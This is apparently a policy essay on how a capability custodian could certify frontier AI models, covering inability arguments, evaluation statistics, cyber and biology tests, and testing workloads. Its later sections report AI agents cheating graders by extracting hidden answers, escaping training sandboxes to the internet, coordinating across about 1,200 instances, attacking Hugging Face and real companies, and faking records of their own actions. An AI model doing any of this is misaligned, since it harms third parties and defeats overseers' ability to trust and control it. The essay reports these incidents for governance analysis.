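Enhancements keep improving, so a certificate also needs an expiry date. Let P be the tested score, T the threshold and r the number of points that better enhancements add each year. The certificate is good for

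(T − P) ÷ r years.

With enhancements adding 8 points a year, a model that scores 40 against a threshold of 60 would reach the threshold in 2.5 years (20 ÷ 8). If the custodian tested it in October 2026, its certificate would lapse in April 2029, even with the model's parameters unchanged.

How long the certificate lasts depends heavily on r, the yearly gain in score. At 16 points a year, the same certificate lasts 15 months. It also depends on the starting score. If a better harness than the testers used was already on sale and would have added 10 points, the true score was 50, and the certificate had only 15 months to run at the original rate. If progress comes in jumps, no annual rate describes it well, and the custodian would need the power to end a certificate early.

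One way to estimate r is to keep an old open-weight model as a reference and test it every year with the best enhancements available. The scores would show how much of the improvement came from the enhancements alone. They would probably understate the rate for new models, because Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from enhancements such as step-by-step prompting.

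Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, with protective measures starting before a model reaches the level that causes concern. The inability argument, the structured case that a model cannot do something dangerous, needs to cover the size of that safety margin. Companies' own safety policies face the same problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even when a model's own capabilities have not changed.

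### Open weights and the builders of scaffolding

An expiry date on a model's certificate is useful only if somebody can act when it passes. The developer of a hosted model can test it again, restrict who may use it or switch it off. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model before the certificate expires. Davidson and colleagues argue that this monitoring reduces the need for a safety margin, since the developer can stop a risky enhancement when it appears.

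Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot change or delete their copies, and they can remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI's team did. The same is true of a closed model after its weights are stolen. A custodian therefore has to make its decision before release, and the decision has to hold for as long as people are likely to use the model.

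In the example, suppose that period is five years. Enhancements would add 5 × 8 = 40 points, so the model would have to score 20 or less to stay under 60 throughout. The model that scored 40 could be offered as a hosted service for two and a half years, but the custodian could not safely allow its publication.

That may be too strict if the law counts only the help a model adds, because better models will probably be available by then. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publication. But they also recognized that if each open release is only slightly better than the last, every one could pass the comparison and open models could still become dangerous over the series.

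Enhancements also raise the question of whom the custodian regulates. Suppose a small software company writes a harness that raises the certified model's score from 40 to 62. The combination is now over the threshold, even though the company trained no model and the developer didn't change the one it had. Monitoring computer chips for large training runs would not reveal this. Davidson and colleagues concluded that governance focused on training should be extended to enhancements and deployment.

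If the custodian's powers apply only to models, it may be unable to stop the company. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes this difficulty in the EU's AI Act, whose rules for the most advanced AI refer to "models" although systems and agents may be becoming important sources of risk. If the powers apply to any system over the threshold, they reach the many developers of ordinary software. AutoGPT, an early program for turning a model into an agent, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023.

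A custodian could avoid regulating the people who build software on a model by putting the duty on whoever hosts it, since the host can see how customers' software uses the model. This doesn't work when the model runs on the customer's own computer. For open-weight models, the choice is between a much stricter test before release and a mandate that extends to the people who build on them.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

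Some critics would say certifying models is a mistake from the start. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that whether an AI is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it. A phishing email, for example, is just an email asking someone to click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

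They argue similarly about biology that information on pathogens is already on the internet and the hard part is laboratory work. Most questions about that work would concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping a terrorist. They allow a few exceptions where the output itself is harmful, such as child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, they think the main defences belong outside the model, in places such as email filters, and that testing should aim to warn defenders about what attackers can now do.

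This is a strong objection to relying on refusals. It is weaker against a custodian that measures capability, because that custodian asks how much a model could help someone, whatever their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out whether AI can automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish, which is close to what a narrow custodian would test. Their view of biology is also out of date. By August 2025, according to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

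Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 support a version of this, because they depended heavily on both the model and the harness. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a difference of 55 points. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points.

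The model also limits what an enhancement can do. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques start to work only when a model is large enough, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss more practice at cyber challenges, but this did not fix its general weaknesses. So although a certificate for a model alone is incomplete, a custodian can ignore scaffolding for models too weak to reach the threshold with any plausible enhancement, and concentrate on those that might reach it with a better harness.

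## What it takes to show that a model lacks a capability

Step 3 puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is harmless. Developers usually meet it with an inability argument, built from test results and a safety margin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the core claim as being that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. The claim therefore has to hold without relying on refusal training or filters.

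An inability argument is one kind of safety case, a document in which engineers in dangerous industries argue that a system is acceptably safe. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain them until the system is decommissioned. An authority limited to dangerous AI capabilities would need a similar argument to support every certificate it issued.

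### An inability argument, link by link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for cyber risk. Here is an argument of this kind, filled in with invented scores.

1. Threat scenario: a person with no technical training wants to break into the computers that run critical infrastructure.
2. Steps the attacker cannot do alone: finding a flaw in the software and writing a program that exploits it.
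3. Test tasks: two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. One set stands for finding flaws, the other for exploiting them.
4. Elicitation: evaluators get the model to show the most it can do on these challenges.
5. Result: the model solves 10% of them. A cybersecurity apprentice with only a search engine solves 40%.
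6. Safety margin: better tools and prompts will not add 30 points before the next test.
7. Conclusion: the model cannot raise the untrained attacker to the apprentice's level, so this scenario poses no unacceptable risk.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. There are some for nearly every link.

Nobody can write out every threat scenario, so the template starts with the easiest, on the reasoning that a model that can't help the least skilled attacker with the simplest attack is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. But AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, and easily complete others that people find hard, so a model might fail the beginner's scenario and still be useful to an expert. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, and developers can't test for those without government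 help.

No list of attacks can include types that haven't been invented yet. For these, Goemans and colleagues fall back on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the argument, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. These measures promise a reaction but don't show that the model lacks the capability. Harm could occur before the company responds, and the company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

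The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of how developers test models, calls the steps that an attacker cannot do alone "bottlenecks". Testing bottlenecks is easier than simulating a whole attack, but it relies on experts having picked the right ones. If they overlook a step that holds attackers back, nobody tests whether the model can help attackers get past it.

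Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to grade, because the solver either finds the hidden string or does not. But each challenge isolates one skill, while a real attack combines many, so separate scores may not reflect what the skills achieve together. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also pick tasks that the model does badly. The pass mark is uncertain too, because it depends on measuring or estimating what people can do without the model, and study volunteers do not have a criminal's motives.

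To show that a model lacks a capability even in the hands of the most skilled attackers, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more work yields little. Some groups have reason to hide their best techniques, and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train on. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get too little time and access to do this work well. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

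The safety margin has to cover later enhancements, which vary widely in size between domains. Goemans and colleagues also rely on cautious thresholds to make up for imperfect elicitation. A developer who uses the same 30-point margin for both later enhancements and imperfect elicitation is counting it twice.

Small doubts about each claim add up. The argument in the example uses six claims to reach its conclusion. If the custodian is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. The model might be harmless even if one claim is false, so the conclusion is at least that likely. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities to the claims as a next step.

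### How much a run of failures proves

Even with perfect tasks and elicitation, the result can mislead by chance. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on p is the highest success rate that would still produce n failures in a row 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

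p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failures | Rule of thumb, 3/n | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Ten failures out of ten sound conclusive, but they are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

An attacker can also retry. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Evaluators who watch a model fail all 100 attempts have not ruled out a 3% success rate, so an attacker with 100 attempts could still have about a 95% chance of succeeding.

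That attacker's chance of success stays below 5% only if the model succeeds on fewer than about 0.05% of attempts. To establish that, evaluators would need around 5,800 attempts without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker makes. This is feasible for a short automated challenge but not for a test that takes days or involves people.

More attempts reduce error from chance, but not error from a bad harness or a token limit that is too low. However, the 3/n rule doesn't account for partial progress. If a model never gets past the first few steps of a long attack, ten failures are much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than the rule implies.

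### The 32-step network attack

AISI's hardest cyber tests are ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. In one range, The Last Ones, the model must steal data from a protected database on a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

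AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the test, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and did not finish in any of its 10 attempts.

Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, which by the formula above rules out only success rates over 26%. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65%. The two ranges overlap, so the number of finished attacks is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is stronger, and the average number of steps is better evidence.

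By the same arithmetic, evaluators could easily have missed the ability. If Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30%, five attempts would all have failed about 17% of the time, and ten attempts about 3% of the time. AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget.

Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading this as weakness at industrial attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. The test-task link failed here because the score did not measure the skill the range was meant to test. The later checkpoint that AISI tested finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

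A completed run is weaker evidence about real targets, because the ranges have no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once given network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

If a custodian's threshold concerns well-defended systems, the range is therefore useful only while models fail it. A model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one, so failure on the range supports an inability argument. Once models pass, the custodian needs a harder test, and AISI is building ranges with active defences.

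### A biology trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, so testing a chatbot alone leaves out what the attacker must do by hand. The most direct way to test that part is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Graders did not know who had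 used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence that AI helped or hindered them.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of them, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which is a reason to give it less weight than the planned one.

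The interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial shows neither that the models helped nor that they were harmless. Its value as evidence depends on where the custodian sets the threshold for danger. If the threshold were a threefold increase, the trial would be decent evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of it for novices like these, but if it were a twofold increase, the question would remain open.

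The trial was too small to answer its question because experts had misjudged the tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance, about four times as many as they had. Experts also expected growing cells to be a bottleneck, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

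Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. A determined attacker might practise more. But real attackers would also face obstacles that the participants did not, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials and nobody had to carry out the whole project from start to finish.

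The trial's results also went out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, newer biology models made far fewer errors in the sequence analysis that many participants had failed to do. A custodian that required a trial like this for each new model would get the results after the model had been replaced.

### A test at its ceiling

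METR's main measure of software ability is a time horizon at 50% success, while AISI's cyber horizon used 80%. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

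| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The largest value in the table's right-hand column is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that could have distinguished strong models from one another.

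For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is also wide, but its upper end of just under six hours is low enough to support a claim that the model could not do long projects reliably, whereas Sol's results have no such upper end.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on a forecast, and step 1 of the argument is that forecasts are unreliable near the frontier. A cyber custodian would also struggle to justify counting the cheating as plain failure, because exploiting a flaw in the test software is a small example of the ability in question.

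### When doubt counts as danger

When a test cannot rule out a dangerous capability, someone has to decide what to do next, as OpenAI had to with its Astra model on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by being able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.

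OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after preliminary tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because of this doubt alone, OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

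Twenty-five days later, tests had confirmed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of them in training, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown ones while working on it. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took control of the host computer. OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical and limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

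Anthropic had made a similar decision a year earlier. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards (*System card*, 2025).

In both cases a company was restricting its own product. If a custodian followed the same rule by law, the reach of its mandate would depend on the quality of its tests. Suppose its threshold is a 10% success rate on a simulated attack, and it regulates any model for which it cannot exclude that rate with 95% confidence. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 26%, so the custodian regulates it, even if the model has no ability at all. The custodian needs 29 attempts without a success to get the upper bound under 10%. If it runs only ten, this test can't clear any model, although the threshold in the statute is the same.

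This is the strongest support that step 3 gives to the fear that the mandate will grow. The mandate can grow without any official stretching the list of dangerous capabilities. Tests only have to get worse relative to the models, as METR's did with Sol.

Requiring proof of danger before the custodian may act has a drawback too. It gives developers a reason to prefer weak tests, because a test that finds nothing leaves them free to release the model. If inconclusive results count against the developer, it has a reason to pay for better tests, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its benchmark. But the custodian has no such reason, and may even gain power from inconclusive tests. A legislature could limit this problem by requiring the custodian to publish, before testing, how many attempts it will make and what result would clear a model.

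### Clearing a model at the higher of two thresholds

Doubt does not always lead to the most severe classification. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to someone with a basic technical background in making known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and found that it had not reached CB-2. It still gave the model broader safeguards than its predecessor, Opus 5, including limits on some biology research that could be used for harm. A developer can therefore add precautions for a model that is below a threshold, which a custodian with a single threshold and a single licence could not easily do.

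The finding about CB-2 is harder to support than the one about CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called this finding much less clear than it was for earlier models. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic based its conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1, mostly on tests run by people, in which the model had failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Such tests are slow, and their results depend on the judgement of the people running them.

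A developer can also change the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had changed its description of CB-2 from significant help in general to replacing the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. The new threshold is harder to reach, so test results that would not have supported an inability argument under the old one can be enough to support it now.

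Anthropic cleared its smaller models mainly by comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that it was also below CB-2. This saves a lot of testing, but the finding for Sonnet 5.5 then depends mainly on the finding for Opus 5.5 being correct. A weaker model can also be better at a particular task. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test of predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still cleared it because it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on longer research tasks.

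## How many runs and releases would have to be tested, and when

Under step 4 of the argument, the custodian must test all frontier runs and all releases. The workload depends on the number of models, the number of tests per model and the length of each test. The number of tests per model depends on when in a model's life the custodian tests it.

### Five moments for a test

Before training, only the plan for a run can be assessed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers look for planned runs that could bring a large jump in ability, such as a new flagship or a run with a new architecture. Some exempt runs below a compute cut-off from full assessment, unless the model is specialised, for example in biological sequences. A custodian could read the same plans and demand protection against theft before the model exists. But it would have to forecast the model's abilities from the plan,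 and forecasts near the frontier have been poor.

During training, evaluators can test checkpoints with measures that take little compute, such as how well the model predicts scientific text. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that track these measures in real time. If a score jumps suddenly, the developer has time to tighten security before the run ends. A low score is weaker evidence, because a half-trained model may do badly on a benchmark only because nobody has fine-tuned it yet. The practice is also new. In October 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported new technical guidance from the UK institute on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

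A test before internal use covers models that staff use but customers never see. This matters most for dangers that don't require a release, such as a model that takes unexpected actions inside the company, or an ability that a foreign state would want to steal. But a model undergoing reinforcement learning already runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage before staff start using it.

Just before release, evaluators can test nearly the same version and harness that customers will get. This is the best time to check whether people with few resources could misuse the model, since they generally need wide access to it before they become a serious threat. A test at this point misses every model the developer keeps for itself.

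After release, evaluators can try new harnesses and see what people do with the model. Testing then may also be their only chance to examine a model whose developer refuses to cooperate, but the model may cause harm before they test it.

### The July 2026 incidents

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what one of them did. The company ran many copies of the model as agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), but all the sandboxes could reach one internal store of software packages. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, an agent had used the store to get onto the internet, and a month later agents had administrator rights over the store.

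The agents' activity crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally deleting the notes, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and looked for ways to cheat.

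OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13 and found that:

- roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board;
- about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets;
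- in about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale.

The agents could already produce the hidden strings, but they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The internal research model was the main one involved. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use.

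A rule that required testing only at release would never have applied to that model. For the same reason, the 2024 Senate bill would not have covered it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, 68 days after the first note.

It is less clear that an extra test would have helped, because OpenAI was testing the model when it broke out. The warning signs were in the training logs. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A custodian would have needed access to those logs, or a rule requiring the company to report such behaviour during training.

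Anthropic's case supports the same point. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber evaluations. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment.

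In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could contact had noticed anything. Searching the logs took two days.

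Both companies had run the models without their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic believes that its own would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. Adding test points therefore adds occasions on which a dangerous model runs with few safeguards, so an authority would have to set standards for the test environment as well as for the model. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

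### What developers promise to test

Developers' own policies give some idea of a workable schedule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them as of December 2025. Nine specify when evaluations should happen, and they differ most in how they define a new model.

| Developer | When it tests | What triggers another test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Quick check of new and existing models, as needed | A fourfold gain in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods), or six months of improved fine-tuning and elicitation |
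| OpenAI (version 2) | Every frontier model meant for outside release, and internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | A major change such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, or an update with unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | First outside release of a new frontier model | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment | Six months since the last quick check |
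| Amazon | During training and before deployment | A major update that could meaningfully raise capabilities |
| Naver | Every three months | A sixfold rise in performance |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, but the older rule is still useful because it was unusually precise. It compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, so small gains added up. If each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5, three updates give a factor of 3.4, which is under the limit, and a fourth gives 5.1, which triggers a full assessment. If the rule had compared each version with the one just before it, updates of this size would never have triggered a full assessment. A custodian that copies such a rule needs to specify in the text which earlier model to compare against.

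Google DeepMind's terms, "meaningful" and "material", leave more to the company's judgement. OpenAI's policy covers some internal agents and lets the company choose an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest severe risk. But the agents in the July incident were in training and evaluation, and it is doubtful whether they counted as "deployed" under the policy.

Two sets of public rules fill part of this gap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. It also requires them to send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to run light, often automated tests at set points during development and a full assessment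 before sale. They also agree to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

### The workload formula

The number of tests that a custodian has to run is

tests a year = (models × test points) + (cleared models × re-tests a year).

The second term is there because certificates expire. The number of tests under way at any time is the yearly total multiplied by the length of a test in days, divided by 365.

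In an illustration with invented numbers, six developers each produce eight candidate models a year, and the custodian tests each one at a checkpoint, before internal use and before release. It clears all 48 and re-tests them every six months, the interval that Microsoft and the European code use. Each test takes 30 days.

- New models need 48 × 3 = 144 tests.
- Cleared models need 48 × 2 = 96 re-tests.
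- The total is 240 tests a year, so about 20 are under way at any time.

Eight models per developer is a modest figure. Anthropic's models of 2026 include Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and these are only the ones with public names. Treating all 48 models as cleared is also a simplification, because some would be over the threshold and the custodian would then have to check their safeguards. The formula leaves out those checks.

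The total is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Tests a year | Under way at any time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 20 |
| New models tested only before release | 144 | 12 |
| Tests take 10 days | 240 | 7 |
| Three minor versions of each model, each tested once | 384 | 32 |
| Four more developers with eight models each | 400 | 33 |
| Third year, with all cleared models still in use | 432 | 36 |

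The last row is easy to overlook. New models arrive at a steady rate, but cleared models accumulate until people stop using them. After three years, 144 cleared models are still in use, and re-tests account for two thirds of the work.

### What evaluators can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the US Commerce Department, comes closest to doing this job in the United States. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were already participating, so all the major US frontier developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation is voluntary, and no statute makes CAISI permanent.

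NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some before release and some after, including evaluations of models that were still unreleased. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. If the work started that year, 40 evaluations took 16 to 28 months, or roughly 17 to 30 a year. The example would require eight to fourteen times as many each year. The comparison is loose because the centre did not define an evaluation, so one may be larger or smaller than a test in the example.

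The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

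Spending all $10 million on 240 tests would allow about $42,000 per test. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on a single set of puzzle games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 in the settings described earlier. METR's investigation of the July incident used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. It also took three people six days at the company, plus further analysis. The incident was extraordinary, so a routine test should cost much less.

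Even if every test cost $400,000, all 240 would cost $96 million, about what Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 for the computing in one training run of 10^26 operations. Frontier developers could afford that, but the US centre could not on its present budget. Evaluators are probably harder to find than money. If each test needed five evaluators, keeping 20 tests under way all year would occupy 100 people with the same scarce skills in cybersecurity and biology that the developers are hiring for.

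### What makes the load lighter or heavier

Automated tests are the fastest. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a model with earlier ones, mostly through automated benchmarks, takes days. Bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, and longer if the first results raise questions. Because trials that simulate a whole attack with human participants are so demanding, the Forum suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI in general, instead of for every model.

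Governments have started to build shared automated tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with the US centre and ran about 30 frontier models on it, the best of which answered about 67% correctly. One test can therefore cover a large share of frontier models. But making a weapon takes more than knowledge of chemistry, so a low score would be stronger evidence for an inability argument than a high score would be against one.

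Shared tests have to stay secret, because developers can train, deliberately or not, on any questions that become public. The centre's parent agency took this approach with a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, secrecy means that a developer that disputes its result cannot inspect the questions.

Sharing results also saves work. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes under its policy that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have already found to be clearly below. A custodian could accept comparisons like this across the industry, and two countries could recognise each other's certificates so that no developer takes the same test twice. But an error about the reference model would carry over to every model compared with it.

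Developers often release minor updates to hosted models, and a custodian that tests every update soon spends more time on them than on new models. If it tests none, a developer can reach the threshold in small steps. A cumulative trigger, like Anthropic's old rule of retesting after a fourfold increase in effective compute, is a reasonable compromise, although it depends on the developer estimating that compute honestly.

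Foreign models are harder to test because a national custodian has no power to demand early access from a company abroad. It loses the first three test points and may see the model only when customers do. If the model is open-weight, the custodian can at least download it and test it without permission. It may then have to repeat the test for as long as people keep using copies, and consider versions others have fine-tuned. This testing cannot stop the original developer from publishing the model, so its main use is to warn defenders.

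The number of models above a fixed compute threshold would also change from year to year. If developers double the compute in a typical run every year, a kind of model that takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations today would reach the senators' line of 10^26 in two years, and the custodian would have to test models no longer considered frontier. A threshold set relative to the largest run so far, such as a tenth of its compute, would keep the number of covered models steadier. But it would also exempt older designs from testing as the frontier advances, even though their capabilities would be no less dangerous than before.

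## Whether the power to inspect becomes power over the whole field

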